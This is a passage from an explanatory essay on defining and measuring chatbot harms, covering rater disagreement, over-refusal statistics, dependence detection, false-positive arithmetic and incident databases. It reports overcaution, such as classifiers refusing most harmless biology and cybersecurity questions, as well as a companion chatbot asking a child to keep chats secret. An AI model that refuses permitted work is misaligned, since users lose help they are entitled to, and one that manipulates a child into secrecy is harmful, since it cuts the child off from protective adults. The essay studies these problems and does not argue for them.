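The psychiatrists disagreed, for example, about whether the replies were clear about the limits of an AI. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 because they wanted an explicit reminder that the chatbot was not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A more detailed form with a written rule would make their scores match, but someone would still have to decide which of them was right.

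There is some evidence that people agree less about subtle harms. Annotators for *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about responses that pity disabled people (0.09 on a similar scale) or erase them (0.18). This is a reason to write precise rules for subtle harms, or to leave out any that nobody can define precisely. It is a weaker reason to leave out every psychological harm, because a definition can cover many harms and still define each one precisely.

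### Refusals and appeals

A wider definition of harm could lead chatbots to refuse more harmless requests. Current models rarely do this on most sensitive topics. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and in September that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives over-refusal rates of 0.05% to 0.23% for three Claude models from 2025.

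Over-refusal is far more common in biology and cybersecurity, where companies fear mass casualties or serious attacks:

- *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical biology prompts to many models, and refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that were deliberately legitimate.
- The testing firm Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.
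- In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate text-based environments, Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. The paper attributes some of the blocks to Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers.

Anthropic knowingly accepts some over-refusal. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and it expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work. So the worst over-refusal now comes from some of the narrowest and most serious categories of harm. But companies mostly measure emotional harms without blocking conversations over them. If they ran equally cautious classifiers for dependence, refusals would probably rise there too.

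A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models, mostly older ones, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were below 1%.

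Refusal is also a poor remedy for emotional harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can hurt a distressed user. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang and Qian (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including mental health professionals. They concluded that evaluators should assess how the chatbot words a refusal, where it refers the user and what happens afterward, as well as whether the refusal was correct.

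A decision made under a narrow rule is easier to appeal only if the company tells the user which rule it applied. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between gambles and sure options, and it refused many of these harmless questions. On one task it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The safety filter gave no reason, so the paper could not explain the refusals. A company that does give reasons can quote the exact words in which a chatbot asked a child to keep a secret, but it would have more trouble proving to a user that they are too attached to a chatbot.

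### Where safety teams should spend their time

The argument for concentrating on grave harms is strongest when a team has limited time and that time would be equally useful on any kind of harm. But a team that has worked on weapons for years may find more faults to fix in other areas. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, categories about a child's relationship with the AI had the highest failure rates. Claude Opus 4.6 failed only 7.0% of all prompts, and those failures mostly involved relationships and mental health.

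A high failure rate doesn't make a harm serious. GPT-5.5 failed 21.7% of the prompts, and its worst categories included emotional dependency, grooming and child exploitation. A team with time to address only one of these should probably choose child exploitation.

Even a team that cares only about preventing deaths may need to detect subtler warning signs. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario had five warning signs, none meant to indicate a crisis on its own. The researchers put all five in one message or spread them through 21 turns of everyday conversation, then checked whether the model's response met the support workers' standards.

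| Models | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

A company that tested only the single message would greatly overestimate how well the first four models protect people. The scripted conversations are less natural than real ones, but people often reveal distress gradually. Peart and colleagues also cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk. California and New York require companion chatbots to respond when a person expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but a person may never state either outright.

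### Privacy and false alarms

To find a pattern that develops over weeks, a company has to analyze weeks of private conversations. The chats that users donated to Nguyen and colleagues covered mental health, sexuality and family conflict, and included details about partners and relatives who had never agreed to take part. The researchers ran their detectors on local machines to avoid sending this material to another company. They warn that a company could also use its records of who is becoming attached to increase engagement, and a business that earns more when people keep talking would have a financial reason to do so.

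Some monitoring needs much less data. The warning signs in Peart and colleagues' test all appeared within one conversation, so a model could respond to them without a long-term profile. A company could also label only the chatbot's replies and keep totals for each version of the model. The nine replies to the 15-year-old in the made-up case would then add to the totals without creating a file on them, but the company would not know that one child had received all nine.

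Nguyen and colleagues also ask who should decide when reliance becomes a problem. Any label contains assumptions about how people ought to seek comfort, and a mistaken label could disrupt a relationship that someone finds supportive.

Such mistakes would be common because dependence is rare. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment, which was OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

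| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags (about 12%) are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.135%. OpenAI makes the same point with rare diseases, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

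A detector that is wrong about most individuals can still help to measure a population. If r is its recall and f is its false-positive rate, then:

share affected = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Here the detector flags 1.1335% of users, so the formula gives (0.011335 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which is 0.15%. But the company has to know f very precisely, because it would estimate 0.26% if it believed f was 0.9%, and 0.04% if it believed f was 1.1%. Changes in the affected share are easier to measure than its level. If an update reduced flags from 1.13% to 1.07% of users, the share would have fallen by about 0.07 percentage points under any of these three values of f, as long as the detector's error rates stayed the same.

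### How a definition changes

Teams can use incident reports to find harms that a definition has missed. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker began with ten categories adapted from CSET's framework. According to AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, these covered injuries, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment, as well as toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to privacy, rights or democracy.

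MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The original omission of the last category is surprising, because few harms have clearer legal definitions. Definitions can also become narrower. CSET's first scheme for the AI Incident Database did include psychological harm, with 18 incidents, compared with 17 for physical health and safety.

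If someone reported the case of the 15-year-old, the tracker could now rate it under psychological harm. But the database relies on voluntary reports, and a report is less likely if the child keeps the chats secret. MIT acknowledges that voluntary reporting biases the sample. It also explains that the tracker does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates individual incidents. For the same reason, it would not capture a million users each becoming slightly lonelier.

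Even a reported incident can be hard to classify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable. MIT says its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises treating trends as indicative.

Users and outside experts can point out other gaps. More than 25 volunteers revised the categories for another incident collection, as described in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). They surveyed about 50 of its users and asked outside experts for comments. They also had several people classify the same incidents, and rewrote definitions where the answers differed. Bentley and colleagues' suicide test went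 through months of public comment, including from people with experience of suicidal thoughts. Its rules now count encouraging reliance on AI over human help as potentially very harmful, so it also covers part of emotional dependence.

These methods mostly find harms that someone has already noticed. To look for others, a company could ask people to read a random sample of conversations without a list of categories and describe anything that troubles them. Anthropic's early red-teamers found problems outside its list of topics when they had that kind of freedom. The company could then add a category, which is fairly easy with a classifier that takes a written policy as input, or include the harm in a published list of exclusions. MIT's note about diffuse harms is a short example of such a list, and it lets readers know that a low count is not evidence that those harms are rare.

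Revising a definition makes results harder to compare over time. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools will change. A company can reduce this problem by scoring at least one model under both the old and new definitions. Otherwise, an apparent improvement might only reflect the new definition.

### Measuring widely and blocking narrowly

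A sensible compromise is to measure many kinds of harm but intervene forcefully for only a few. One way to do this, in line with Nguyen and colleagues' advice to respond in proportion to the evidence, is:

| Action | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish totals for each model | Mostly the company | A detector with known error rates |
| Delay a model's release | The company and people waiting for the model | A clear drop on a validated test |
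| Replace one chatbot reply | The user, slightly | A precise rule about the wording |
| Ask users what they think before giving advice | The user, slightly | A repeated pattern |
| Restrict an account or alert a parent | The user, perhaps severely | Human review and a way to appeal |

The compromise would fail if companies treated everything outside the blocking rules as optional. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range associated with the company's second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets. That may well be right, but Anthropic released the model without a clear answer on whether it had reached the threshold. OpenAI likewise released GPT-5.5 after its score on emotional reliance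 fell, without publishing a minimum acceptable score.

A company can delay a model that encourages dependence more than its predecessor did without deciding whether any particular person is dependent. The risk of false alarms about individuals is therefore a good argument against restricting accounts, but a weak one against release gates.

A company can also block a chatbot's reply without restricting the user. If a companion chatbot is about to ask a 15-year-old to keep their chats secret, the company can have it write a different reply. If the request was about a surprise party, the teenager misses one message.
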